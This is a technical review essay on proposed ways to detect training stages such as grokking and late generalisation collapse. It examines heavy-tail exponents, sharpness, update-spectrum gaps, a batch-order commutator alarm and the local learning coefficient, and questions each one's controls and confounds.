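Heavy-tailed self-regularisation, the theory behind WeightWatcher, treats values above about 5 or 6 as close to random, 2 as ideal, and values below 2 as a sign of overfitting. Prakash and Martin tested this by training the MNIST network on 1,000 images for 10 million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy began to rise quickly after about 100,000 steps and peaked at about 1 million. It then fell to around 50% while training accuracy remained perfect, a late collapse they call "anti-grokking".

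In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) added a run with smaller initial weights and a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. The table combines results from both papers.

| Network | Before generalising | After generalising | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, main run, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, main run, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
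| MNIST, smaller initial weights, first layer | 8.88 | 2.59 | 1.23 |
| MNIST, smaller initial weights, second layer | 3.84 | 2.77 | 1.49 |
| Modular addition, mean of eight matrices | 4.10 | 2.02 | 3.89 |

On MNIST, α separates the phases better than the weight norm does. The norm rose throughout the main run, so it did not mark either generalisation or collapse. In a comparison run with weight decay, test accuracy stayed near its peak for a long time and the average α levelled off near 2, which also supports using α to mark the phases.

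The modular-addition result is a problem for any fixed rule. During the collapse, the average α climbed back to nearly its original value instead of falling below 2. An α of about 4 could therefore mean that the network hasn't generalised yet or that it has stopped generalising. Prakash and Martin suggest that α may be unreliable in this case because outliers distort the fit. They may be right, but the same objection could apply to MNIST, where the collapse also produced outliers. The mean of 0.9 in the first row is also suspicious, because the formula above can't give a value below 1. That figure presumably depends on an upper cut-off in the fit.

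### Does α date a boundary?

Prakash and Martin averaged α over three windows and got 8.88 for steps 100 to 50,000, 2.59 for steps 50,000 to 500,000, and 1.23 after that. They based the windows on the phases of the accuracy curve rather than on α, so the averages can't show when anything changed.

A steadily changing quantity would have different averages in three successive windows even if there were no boundary between them. If α fell linearly with the logarithm of the step, from 10 at step 100 to 1 at step 10 million, and measurements were evenly spaced on that scale, its averages in these windows would be about 7.6, 4.2 and 2.2. The measured averages fall more unevenly, but a smooth curve that drops quickly and then levels off could produce them. The first window also includes much of the period when the network was still fitting its training data, since training accuracy averaged only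 73% there. Some of the fall from 8.88 to 2.59 may therefore reflect ordinary fitting rather than grokking.

The two layers also suggest different times for a transition. In this run, the first layer's average fell by 6.29 between the first two windows and by 1.36 between the last two. The second layer's average fell by 1.07 and then by 1.28. A detector would need a rule for combining layers, and averaging them would mostly reproduce the first layer's change.

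It is also unclear whether α gives early warning of the collapse. In the 2025 paper, α starts to fall below 2 before test accuracy drops, but in the 2026 paper it does so just after the drop. The 2026 paper uses α as a secondary signal, and its main signal is the number of "correlation traps". WeightWatcher finds these by shuffling the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement, and looking for eigenvalues that still lie far above the random range. A few extremely large weights can cause a trap. In the 200-by-784 layer, a single weight about 42 times the standard deviation of the others would be enough.

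Traps are more consistent than α across the two tasks. On modular addition, there were none before the collapse and an average of 4.9 per matrix afterwards. But for the main MNIST run at peak test accuracy, the 2025 paper lists one trap in each of the first two layers, while the 2026 paper lists none. Traps also appeared in the run with weight decay, where accuracy declined only slightly. Since a few huge weights can produce traps, it would be worth checking whether the largest weight in each layer is just as good an indicator.

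Verma found a different order of events in transformers trained on modular arithmetic, where heavy tails formed as grokking began and not during the late collapse. Not every run collapsed, and 16 of 20 still generalised after 20,000 epochs. These transformers used layer normalisation and Prakash and Martin's networks didn't, which might explain the difference. Either way, the appearance of a heavy tail doesn't identify one particular transition.

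A fair test would run a changepoint method on α without using the accuracy curve, then compare when the detected changes occur with when generalisation and collapse occur. It would also need runs in which neither happens, to count false alarms. Neither of Prakash and Martin's papers reports such a test.

### Evidence from larger models

Most of these experiments used networks with fewer than a million parameters. Verma's largest transformer had 85 million, but its task was still modular arithmetic. Prakash and Martin report that two large language models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, have unusually many layers with α below 2, which they suggest could harm performance. They examined only the finished models, so their results can't show when a layer's α fell below 2 or whether anything else changed at the same time.

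With a moderate amount of compute, an analyst could test this directly by estimating α for every layer at each Pythia checkpoint and checking whether it changes sharply around steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form. The larger Pythia models have matrices with a thousand or more singular values, so the estimates should be less noisy than those for the MNIST network.

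## Do curvature, gradients and updates mark a transition?

The weight norm and α describe the weights at one checkpoint. Other candidate detectors measure the shape of the loss around those weights, or the direction the weights are moving. Curvature is a poor guide to stages because its level depends on the learning rate for much of a run. The movement of the weights looks more promising, since one statistic fell in all 12 grokking runs and in only one of 24 others. But most of those other runs also lacked weight decay, which alone could explain much of the difference.

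### Measuring curvature without the full Hessian

The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how those slopes change as the weights move. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most. Its trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, measures total curvature.

A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so nobody computes it in full. Multiplying the Hessian $H$ by a vector $v$ is much cheaper, because it takes only two gradients:

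$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta + \epsilon v) - \nabla L(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

To estimate the sharpness, an analyst starts with a random vector $v$, then repeatedly multiplies it by the Hessian $H$ and rescales it to length 1. Each multiplication stretches the vector's component along the top eigenvector more than any other component. If the two largest eigenvalues are 100 and 50, the top component doubles relative to the next one each time, so after ten rounds it has grown by a factor of about 1,000 relative to that component. Once $v$ has settled, $v \cdot Hv$ is the sharpness. Hutchinson's estimator uses similar multiplications to estimate the trace, by averaging $z \cdot Hz$ over many random vectors $z$ whose entries are +1 or −1.

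Fisher information measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to changes in the weights. To compute it, an analyst samples outputs from the model's own predicted distribution and takes the gradient $g$ of each output's log-probability with respect to the weights. The Fisher information matrix is the average of $gg^\top$. Its trace is the average squared length of $g$, so it can be computed without second derivatives.

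### Why sharpness follows the learning rate

The simplest curved loss is $L = \tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$, with one weight $x$ and curvature $h$. Its gradient is $hx$, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \eta h x = (1-\eta h)\,x$$

The weight approaches the minimum only if $1-\eta h$ lies between −1 and 1, so $h$ must be below $2/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 190, each step multiplies $x$ by −0.9, so the weight jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but gets closer. At 210, the factor is −1.1 and the jumps grow without end. Halving the learning rate to 0.005 raises the limit to 400.

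On a quadratic the curvature is fixed, but in a neural network it changes during training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on the whole training set. The sharpness rose until it passed $2/\eta$, and the weights then began to oscillate. Training didn't diverge, and the loss continued to fall over longer periods while the sharpness stayed close to that limit. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), Zhu, Wang and colleagues write that the sharpness is often above $2/\eta$ during training but ends up just below it.

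This makes it harder to detect stages from sharpness. The clearest feature of such a sharpness curve is the bend where it reaches the limit, and the height of that bend depends on the learning rate. When Cohen and colleagues lowered the learning rate partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again, until it reached the new limit. A changepoint method would mark both the start and the end of that rise as changepoints, even if the network was learning the same things as before.

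The bend marks a real change in how the optimiser behaves. It could help an analyst tell when training became unstable, but it doesn't show that the model has learned a new skill.

### Adam and Muon have different limits

The optimiser Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. The stability limit then applies to the curvature after the same rescaling, known as the preconditioned sharpness. According to *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), it settles at

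$$\frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

where $\beta_1$ controls how much of the previous updates carries over into the next. With the common setting of 0.9, the limit is $38/\eta$, and with 0.8 it is $18/\eta$. The ordinary sharpness can meanwhile continue to rise. Two analysts of the same run could therefore see a plateau or a steady climb, depending on which sharpness they had measured.

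*Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes work by Andreyev and Beneventano on small-batch training, in which the quantity near the limit is "batch sharpness", the curvature along the gradients of individual batches. In the experiments of *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), the adaptive version of the edge disappeared with Muon, possibly because Muon's updates line up poorly with the directions of high curvature. What keeps Muon stable is still unclear. It may have its own edge under a different definition of sharpness, since it is closely related to non-Euclidean gradient descent, and *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites a paper by Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues titled *Non-Euclidean gradient descent operates at the edge of stability*.

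Could the stability limit itself explain a transition? Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, argue that it can. They trained small networks on modular addition with AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay, and approximated the limit as

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\left(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon\right)$$

where $v$ is the running average of squared gradients and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For addition modulo 41, the generalising solution was 721 times as sharp as the initial limit allowed. On their account, the network has to wait about 200,000 steps until $v$ has grown enough to make that solution stable.

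The figure of 721 is less impressive than it looks, because the initial limit leaves out $v$ and depends only on $\epsilon$. An $\epsilon$ ten times smaller would make the same solution appear to exceed the limit by ten times as much. The direction of the change in sharpness may not generalise either. In Xu (2026), *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, the loss of a network that had grokked was very flat along the main directions of its updates, with a curvature of 0.08 along the leading one, while a network that had only memorised reached 1.84. The task was different and the measurements covered only a few directions, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But a detector can't rely on grokking to change sharpness in a particular direction.

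### Fisher information and gradient noise

Some older work did link Fisher information to a real period of learning. Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained image classifiers on blurred pictures for part of the run and sharp pictures for the rest. Blur early in training permanently lowered accuracy, while the same blur later did little harm. The trace of the Fisher information rose quickly in the early epochs and then declined, and the networks were most vulnerable to blur roughly when the trace was high. The researchers called this vulnerable period a critical learning period, by analogy with the early months in which an animal's vision develops.

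The evidence for this period is stronger than for most stages because it comes from an intervention, which shows when the period occurs without relying on the Fisher curve. Still, one early rise and fall divides a run only coarsely and gives little information about later transitions.

Gradient noise scale compares the disagreement between examples with the gradient they share. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues introduced it in 2018 to estimate how large a batch is worth using. If $G$ is the average gradient and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples, the simple version is

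$$B = \frac{\mathrm{trace}(\Sigma)}{\|G\|^2}$$

The noise scale tends to rise as the loss falls, because the average gradient shrinks. If its length halves while the disagreement stays the same, $B$ quadruples. A method that looks for jumps in level would divide this rise into false stages, just as it does with a falling loss. A sudden departure from the usual relationship between noise scale and loss would be more informative, but detecting one requires a good baseline.

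### A gap in the spectrum of updates

In a series of papers from 2026, Yongzhong Xu looks for transitions in the directions of the weight updates. The basic procedure appears in Xu (2026), *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*. Take the 20 most recent updates $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_{20}$ to a transformer's attention weights, each a list of 131,072 numbers, and compute the inner product of every pair:

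$$G_{ij} = \delta_i \cdot \delta_j$$

The result, called the Gram matrix, has only 20 rows and 20 columns, but it retains the information about how the updates are arranged relative to each other. Its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, which measure how much the weights moved along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If all 20 updates point the same way, only $\sigma_1$ is above zero. Xu tracks the gap between the second and third eigenvalues:

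$$g_{23} = \sigma_2^2 - \sigma_3^2$$

The experiments used six operations modulo 97, with three seeds each, with and without weight decay. Four of the operations, including addition and multiplication, grokked with weight decay. The other two, $a^2+ab+b^2$ and $a^3+ab$, never did within the training budget.

| Operations | Weight decay | Runs | Runs in which the gap fell | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
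| Four that can grok | Yes | 12 | 12 | 40-fold |
| The same four | No | 12 | 0 | 1.2-fold |
| Two that don't grok | Yes | 6 | 1 | 1.5-fold |
| The same two | No | 6 | 0 | 1.1-fold |

The gap fell by a factor of 15 to 110 in the grokking runs, so the contrast is large, but its meaning is less clear because the gap depends on the size of the updates as well as their arrangement. If the first three singular values are 4, 3 and 1, the gap is 3² − 1² = 8. If every update then becomes ten times smaller, the gap falls to 0.08, although the updates point in the same directions. Updates that shrank by a factor of 4 to 10 could account for all the falls in the top row.

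The measurement also relies on the accuracy curve. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) measures the size of the fall by dividing the highest gap before grokking by the gap at the grokking step. This shows that the gap was lower by the time the network generalised, but calculating it requires already knowing the grokking step.

### Weight decay is the problem with the controls

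Of the 24 control runs, 18 had no weight decay. These 18 differ from the grokking runs in both weight decay and grokking, so they can't show which of the two the gap depends on.

Xu's own results suggest that weight decay matters a great deal. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* splits each update into the parts that come from the gradient and from weight decay. The tasks were Dyck, in which a network reports how deeply nested each parenthesis is, and SCAN, in which it translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Before grokking, the gradient supplied 98% of the movement along the leading direction on Dyck and 89% on SCAN. At grokking, weight decay, which shrinks the weights, supplied about 95% and 99.8%. A run without weight decay can't show that pattern, regardless of what the network has learned.

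The difference is also visible before any network groks. In the arithmetic runs, Xu measured the ratio between neighbouring singular values at the main break in the spectrum. In that period it averaged 1.40 with weight decay and 2.83 without it, and the two ranges didn't overlap. A detector based on this ratio could identify the runs that used weight decay, but the analyst would already know which ones did.

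The informative comparison is therefore with the six runs that had weight decay and didn't grok. The table gives one false alarm in six, but Xu's papers give conflicting accounts of it. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* describes it as a late event at step 41,700 in an operation that doesn't grok. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* attributes the event at that step to a run without weight decay, which grokked late. If the second account is right, the six runs produced no false alarms, and the event is evidence for the method. The averages also support the second account, since a single 15-fold fall would have raised the average for six runs to at least 2.5, and the reported average is 1.5.

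Six runs are too few to settle the matter. With no false alarms in six, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval), and with one it could be 58%. The runs also cover only two operations, and something else about those operations might explain why their gaps behave differently. A better control would use addition with the same weight decay but too little training data to generalise.

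The abstract of Xu (2026), *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, makes the broader claim that changes in the gap preceded every grokking event, in 24 of 24 runs with weight decay and 1 of 24 without. The body of the paper shows that these numbers count the runs that grokked, so they aren't a detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate. They also leave out the six arithmetic runs that had weight decay and never grokked. In the Dyck and SCAN controls, the gap also declined over training. Xu reasonably distinguishes this gradual decline from the sharper one in grokking runs, but counting false alarms requires a numerical rule for telling the two apart.

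### What happened with a fixed rule

Xu later tested such a rule in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026), using a two-layer network that learns addition modulo 71. The detector uses the ratio of the second eigenvalue to the third, which doesn't depend on the overall size of the updates. From epoch 100 on, it raises an alarm when the ratio grows more than about 2.7-fold within 25 epochs.

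The detector raised an alarm in all 15 grokking runs, tightly clustered around epoch 174, and in none of the 15 runs without weight decay. But the alarm came a median of 35 epochs after test accuracy had reached 99%, so it confirms grokking that the accuracy curve would already have shown.

The detector is also sensitive to the activation function and the window length. When Xu replaced the network's squaring activation with ReLU, a much more common choice, the networks still grokked but the detector raised no alarm in any of 15 runs. With a window of 20 or 30 updates, the detector gave no false alarms in three controls, but with 5 or 10 it gave false alarms in all three. At a window of 10, it also missed two of the three grokking runs.

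These runs cast doubt on the original gap too. In the control that Xu examined in detail, the three largest eigenvalues all shrank to about 0.0001 by epoch 250, so the difference between the second and third must have almost vanished. A rule based on a large fall in $g_{23}$ would probably have raised a false alarm, because the network never grokked.

In the same paper, another statistic seemed to predict grokking until Xu tested it with better controls. The statistic, based on similarities between the network's internal activations, at first perfectly separated 15 grokking runs from 15 controls, about 84 epochs in advance. Xu then tried it on 60 runs with different moduli and amounts of training data. It signaled grokking in all 60, including those that failed to grok, and nearly always between epochs 11 and 25.

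### The gap in language models

*Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) reports the ratio of the second singular value to the third in the update spectrum of a 51-million-parameter language model. The ratio rose, levelled off and then collapsed at about step 7,500, with a spread of only 300 steps across four seeds. The validation loss flattened at about the same time. The collapse is a plausible stage boundary, but the four runs shared one training recipe, so their agreement doesn't show whether the recipe or the learning caused the collapse.

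Whether the ratio gives early warning depends on the window size. Changes in the ratio came before changes in the validation loss with a window of 20 updates, but after them with a window of 10. Xu regards this as a property of the training dynamics at different timescales, but an analyst could get either answer by choosing the window.

Xu also switched a 124-million-parameter model from one collection of web text to another at step 17,800. Different ways of analysing the spectrum dated the switch to step 18,000 or 18,200, one or two checkpoints late. The learning-rate schedule changed at the same point, however, so the data may not have been the only cause. The loss alone would also have been enough to find the switch, since it dropped by 0.129 between neighbouring checkpoints after falling by only 0.042 over the previous 3,800 steps.

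The number of dominant directions also depends on the optimiser. For the 51-million-parameter model, *Spectral Edge Dynamics* reports two with AdamW and one with Muon. But the method needs little storage. Xu found that random projections can reduce each update to 100 numbers, with an average error of 7.4% in the ratio and a worst error of 20%.

### Does the order of two batches give early warning?

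Xu's other detector measures whether the order of training batches matters. From the same starting weights, take one gradient step on batch $A$ and then one on batch $B$, which leads to $\theta_{AB}$. Then start again and take the steps in the opposite order, which leads to $\theta_{BA}$. The commutator defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the lengths of the two steps:

$$D = \frac{\|\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\|}{\|\eta g_A\|\,\|\eta g_B\|} \approx \frac{\|H_B g_A - H_A g_B\|}{\|g_A\|\,\|g_B\|}$$

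Here $g_A$ and $H_A$ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on batch $A$. If the loss had no curvature, the order wouldn't matter and $D$ would be zero. The alarm goes off when $D$ first exceeds both 20 and ten times its level at the start of training.

In all 12 arithmetic runs that grokked, Xu found that the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. This is a substantial lead, since grokking took about 1,900 to 3,400 steps on average, depending on the operation. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) extends the test to Dyck and SCAN, where the lead was as long as 112,000 steps.

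But a long lead is only useful if the alarm helps predict when grokking will happen. The table shows the results for three seeds at each of three settings.

| Task and learning rate | Step of the alarm | Step of grokking |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000; 1,500; 1,500 | 1,800; 16,000; 4,000 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200; 200; 200 | 2,900; 4,400; 7,500 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 13,500; 1,000; 9,000 | 29,000; 44,000; 32,000 |

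At the middle setting, the alarm always came at step 200, although one network took 2.6 times as long to grok as another. At the bottom setting, the network with the earliest alarm was the last to grok.

Xu emphasises that the lead time grows slightly faster than the grokking time, following a power law with an exponent of 1.18 on SCAN. An alarm that always went off at step 1,000 would produce nearly the same result. Its lead would be 700 steps for the SCAN run that grokked at step 1,700 and 114,000 steps for the one that grokked at step 115,000, giving an exponent of about 1.21. The power law is therefore weak evidence that the alarm tracks how close a run is to grokking.

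The alarm may instead respond to memorisation. The numerator of $D$ contains one gradient in each term, while the denominator multiplies two gradients. If the gradients become ten times smaller and the curvature stays the same, $D$ becomes ten times larger. Gradients shrink when a network fits its training data, which in grokking always happens before generalisation. The curvature often shrinks too, so smaller gradients may not fully explain the alarm. Plotting the gradient norm next to $D$ would be an easy check.

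The false alarms are consistent with this explanation. In the two arithmetic operations that never grok, $D$ rose to 30–50 times its starting level, well past the tenfold threshold. It eventually rose at least 513-fold in the grokking runs, but Xu acknowledges that the curves overlap early on, when a warning would be useful. Without weight decay, the operations that can grok also showed a comparable rise but didn't generalise. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* reports no false positives on Dyck and SCAN, but only in the sense that none of the control networks grokked. It doesn't give the number of controls in which the alarm went off. The detector also missed one SCAN run that grokked.

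Interventions provide some evidence that the directions involved matter. Restricting the gradient to a few learned directions delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. But pushing the weights along the commutator direction didn't change the grokking time in arithmetic, so a high $D$ doesn't by itself make grokking happen sooner there.

Xu wrote the whole series alone, and there seems to be no independent replication of either detector. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) also looks for grokking in modular addition and reports a threshold, a false-positive rate and a lead time, but it uses a different statistic. Xu's code is public, and Xu estimates that repeating the main arithmetic study would take only about nine hours on a single Apple computer.

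## Does the local learning coefficient find stages the loss hides?

Sharpness measures how fast the loss rises in its steepest direction, but a large network also has many directions in which the loss hardly rises. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this degeneracy, the freedom to change the weights without raising the loss. It was most useful late in the training of a small regression transformer, when it fell a long way while the loss barely moved. Earlier in the same run, its changes almost exactly mirrored those of the loss, so it added little information.

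### Why w² and w⁴ have different coefficients

Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and its loss is $w^2$. The weights with a loss below some tolerance $\epsilon$ lie between $-\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $\epsilon^{1/2}$, an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$. If the loss is $w^4$, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$. Dividing $\epsilon$ by 10,000 shrinks the interval 100-fold for $w^2$ but only 10-fold for $w^4$. The LLC is the exponent of $\epsilon$, so it is 1/2 for $w^2$ and 1/4 for $w^4$.

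With more weights, the interval becomes a volume $V(\epsilon)$. As the tolerance approaches zero, the volume behaves like

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\ln 1/\epsilon)^{m-1}$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number, often 1. When the loss is a sum of separate terms, their contributions to the LLC add up. Each quadratic direction contributes 1/2, each quartic direction 1/4, and a weight with no effect contributes nothing. The LLC of $w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4$ is therefore 1.

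The Hessian doesn't distinguish the last two cases. At zero, the second derivative of $w^4$ is zero, as it is for a weight with no effect. Conversely, $100w^2$ is 100 times as sharp as $w^2$, but both have an LLC of 1/2 because the factor of 100 changes only $c$. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* therefore advises against thinking of the LLC as the breadth of a basin.

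The reason to expect the LLC to mark stages comes from singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian inference in models such as neural networks, where many settings of the weights give the same function. With $n$ training examples, inference favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where $L$ is the region's best loss. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but an LLC 10 higher. The simpler solution wins until $0.01n$ exceeds $10\ln n$, at about 9,100 examples, and then the preference switches. On this account, learning moves in jumps from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones. But ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, and its steps aren't the theory's $n$, so using the LLC to divide a training run relies on an analogy.

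### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC by sampling weights $w$ near a checkpoint $w^*$:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\left[\text{average loss of the samples} - \text{loss at } w^*\right]$$

The sampler visits weights with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta\,\ell(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right)$$

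where $\ell$ is the loss on the data. The setting $n\beta$ controls how strongly the sampler prefers low losses, and $\gamma$ how strongly it stays near the checkpoint. If many nearby weights have low losses, the average stays low and so does the estimate. Without the $\gamma$ term, a quadratic direction gives exactly 1/2 and a quartic one exactly 1/4.

To draw the samples, an analyst uses stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles training with added noise. Each step of size $s$ is

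$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \tfrac{s}{2}\left[n\beta\, g + \gamma(w-w^*)\right] + \text{noise of variance } s$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on a batch of data.

The $\gamma$ term makes the estimate depend on curvature, although the LLC itself doesn't. For a direction with curvature $h$, the expected contribution is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

With the settings used for the language model described below ($n\beta$ = 21.7 and $\gamma$ = 100), $w^2$ contributes 0.15 to the estimate and $100w^2$ contributes 0.49. So in practice the estimate is closer to a count of the directions whose curvature exceeds about 5.

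A bigger theoretical problem is that the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints aren't at one. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanies the original research, calls estimating it at these checkpoints anyway "a slight sleight of hand". If the loss still slopes downwards at a checkpoint, the samples drift downhill and the estimate comes out too low. A constant slope $g$ lowers the estimate by $(n\beta)^2g^2/\gamma$, or $4.7g^2$ with the same settings. A larger $\gamma$ reduces this error but makes the estimate depend more on curvature.

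### Ten stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, applied the LLC to two transformers. One was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression from examples in its input. Each input sequence listed pairs of $x$ and $y$ generated by a new random linear rule, and the network had to infer the rule from earlier pairs to predict the next $y$. A revised version of the paper was published in 2025 as *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*.

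The table shows the stages of the language model (LM) and the regression transformer (LR).

| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learned two-word statistics |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learned common longer phrases and began using word position |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that attend to the previous token began to form |
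| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads formed |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Not identified |
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learned the best prediction that ignores earlier pairs |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learned to infer the rule from earlier pairs |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Many weights in the final layer normalisation fell to zero |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same collapse spread to earlier layers |
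| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Not identified |

Both versions use the same automatic rule to set the boundaries. It smooths the LLC curve, computes its slope against the logarithm of the step, and puts a boundary wherever the slope is zero or nearly zero. The 2024 version also used essential dynamics (discussed below) to look for supporting evidence in the model's outputs, while the published version relies on the LLC alone.

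Some stage boundaries depend on how close to zero the analyst requires the LLC's slope to be. In the language model, the LLC switches between rising and falling at steps 6,500 and 8,500, so its slope has to cross zero there. At steps 900 and 17,000 the LLC rises on both sides, so these steps count as boundaries only if the tolerance for a near-zero slope is wide enough. The regression boundaries at steps 1,000 and 126,000 depend on the tolerance in the same way. When Hoogland and colleagues relaxed it, several more candidate boundaries appeared in the regression run.

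The boundary at step 900 matches the model's behaviour best, even though it depends on the tolerance. Around that step, the model's predictions came closest to those based on two-word statistics alone. At about the same time, removing the information about word positions began to raise the loss, having made no difference before. The later boundaries match less closely. The previous-token heads kept developing through both LM3 and LM4, and the heads that would form the induction circuit had started working together in LM2, before their attention patterns changed.

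Hoogland and colleagues also drew the boundaries before looking for changes in each stage. A model that is still learning will usually change in some describable way over several thousand steps, so they might have found a match for any boundary. It would help to know how many equally good descriptions they could have found for four boundaries placed at random.

The stages themselves are less likely to be due to chance, because the published version repeats both experiments with five seeds and finds LM1 to LM4 and LR1 to LR5 every time. The repetition matters most for LM3, because a dip of 1.57 in a single run could easily be noise. LM5 splits into further stages in three of the five runs, but the LLC estimates are noisy that late in training, and the paper draws no conclusions from the split.

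### How much does the LLC add to the loss?

The formula for the estimated LLC includes the loss at the checkpoint. If that loss falls while the average loss of the samples around the checkpoint stays the same, the estimate rises by exactly $n\beta$ times the fall. The published settings are enough to check how much of each change in the LLC arose this way. Dividing the change in the LLC by $n\beta$ (21.7 for the language model and 66.7 for regression) and adding the change in the checkpoint's loss gives the change in the samples' average loss.

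| Stage | Change in the checkpoint's loss | Change in the samples' average loss |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | −2.33 | −1.11 |
| LM2 | −1.22 | −0.18 |
| LM3 | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| LM4 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| LM5 | −0.34 | −0.26 |
| LR1 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| LR2 | −2.21 | +0.02 |
| LR3 | −0.07 | −0.25 |
| LR4 | −0.05 | −0.71 |
| LR5 | −0.029 | +0.02 |

The calculation is approximate because it combines a test loss with losses from the sampler's batches, but in LR1 and LR2 the result is very close to zero. The weights that the sampler visited at step 40,000 had on average no lower loss than those it visited at the start of training, so the rise of 170 in the LLC reflects the fall in the checkpoint's loss. The same is true of LM4, when the induction heads formed, and of most of LM2.

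This fits the observation in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* that the first two regression boundaries are clearly visible in the loss. Singular learning theory also predicts that the LLC rises when a network finds a more accurate solution, so the agreement doesn't prove that the estimates are wrong. But a true scaling exponent shouldn't depend on the sampler's settings. If doubling $n\beta$ roughly doubled the estimates for LR1 and LR2, they would be measuring a gap in loss, not an exponent.

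Over LR3 and LR4, by contrast, the checkpoint's loss fell by only 0.12, while the average loss of the samples fell by 0.96. The network had become much less sensitive to changes in its weights, which makes sense if many of its normalisation weights had dropped to zero and the weights feeding into them no longer mattered. During the same stages, the network got worse at regression on unusually large inputs but kept improving on typical ones. Here the LLC points to a real change that the loss would not reveal. A simpler test, such as adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights and recording the loss, might also have found it.

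The published version also compares the LLC with the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian in the regression run. The Hessian statistics show only one of the four boundaries, and from about step 20,000 the curvature falls while the LLC is still rising. However, the comparison treats the LLC's boundaries as correct, so it shows that the measures differ but not which is better. It also puts the Hessian at a disadvantage, because a few very steep directions dominate both the trace and the largest eigenvalues. A fairer comparison would count all the eigenvalues above a threshold, which is roughly what the LLC estimate does.

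### Do samplers recover a known coefficient?

For most networks, nobody knows the true LLC, so estimates can't be checked against it. Deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in a row, are an exception because mathematicians have worked out their LLC exactly. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters. The best was a version of SGLD that adapts its step size to each weight, using a running average of squared gradients. Even in large networks, the samplers' estimates were informative about the true values.

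No theory explains why this works. The usual guarantees for SGLD assume that the gradient doesn't grow too fast as the weights move away from the minimum. The loss of a deep linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so its gradient violates this assumption when $N > 1$. Related results show that the basic algorithm can diverge in such cases. Hitchcock and Hoogland argue that a sampler may still describe the area around one minimum correctly even if it can't explore the whole landscape.

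The benchmark supports the estimator only under conditions easier than those in stage detection. It tests the estimator at optimal weights, but most checkpoints available for finding stages come from the middle of training. The stage experiments also used plain SGLD, not the adaptive version that did best.

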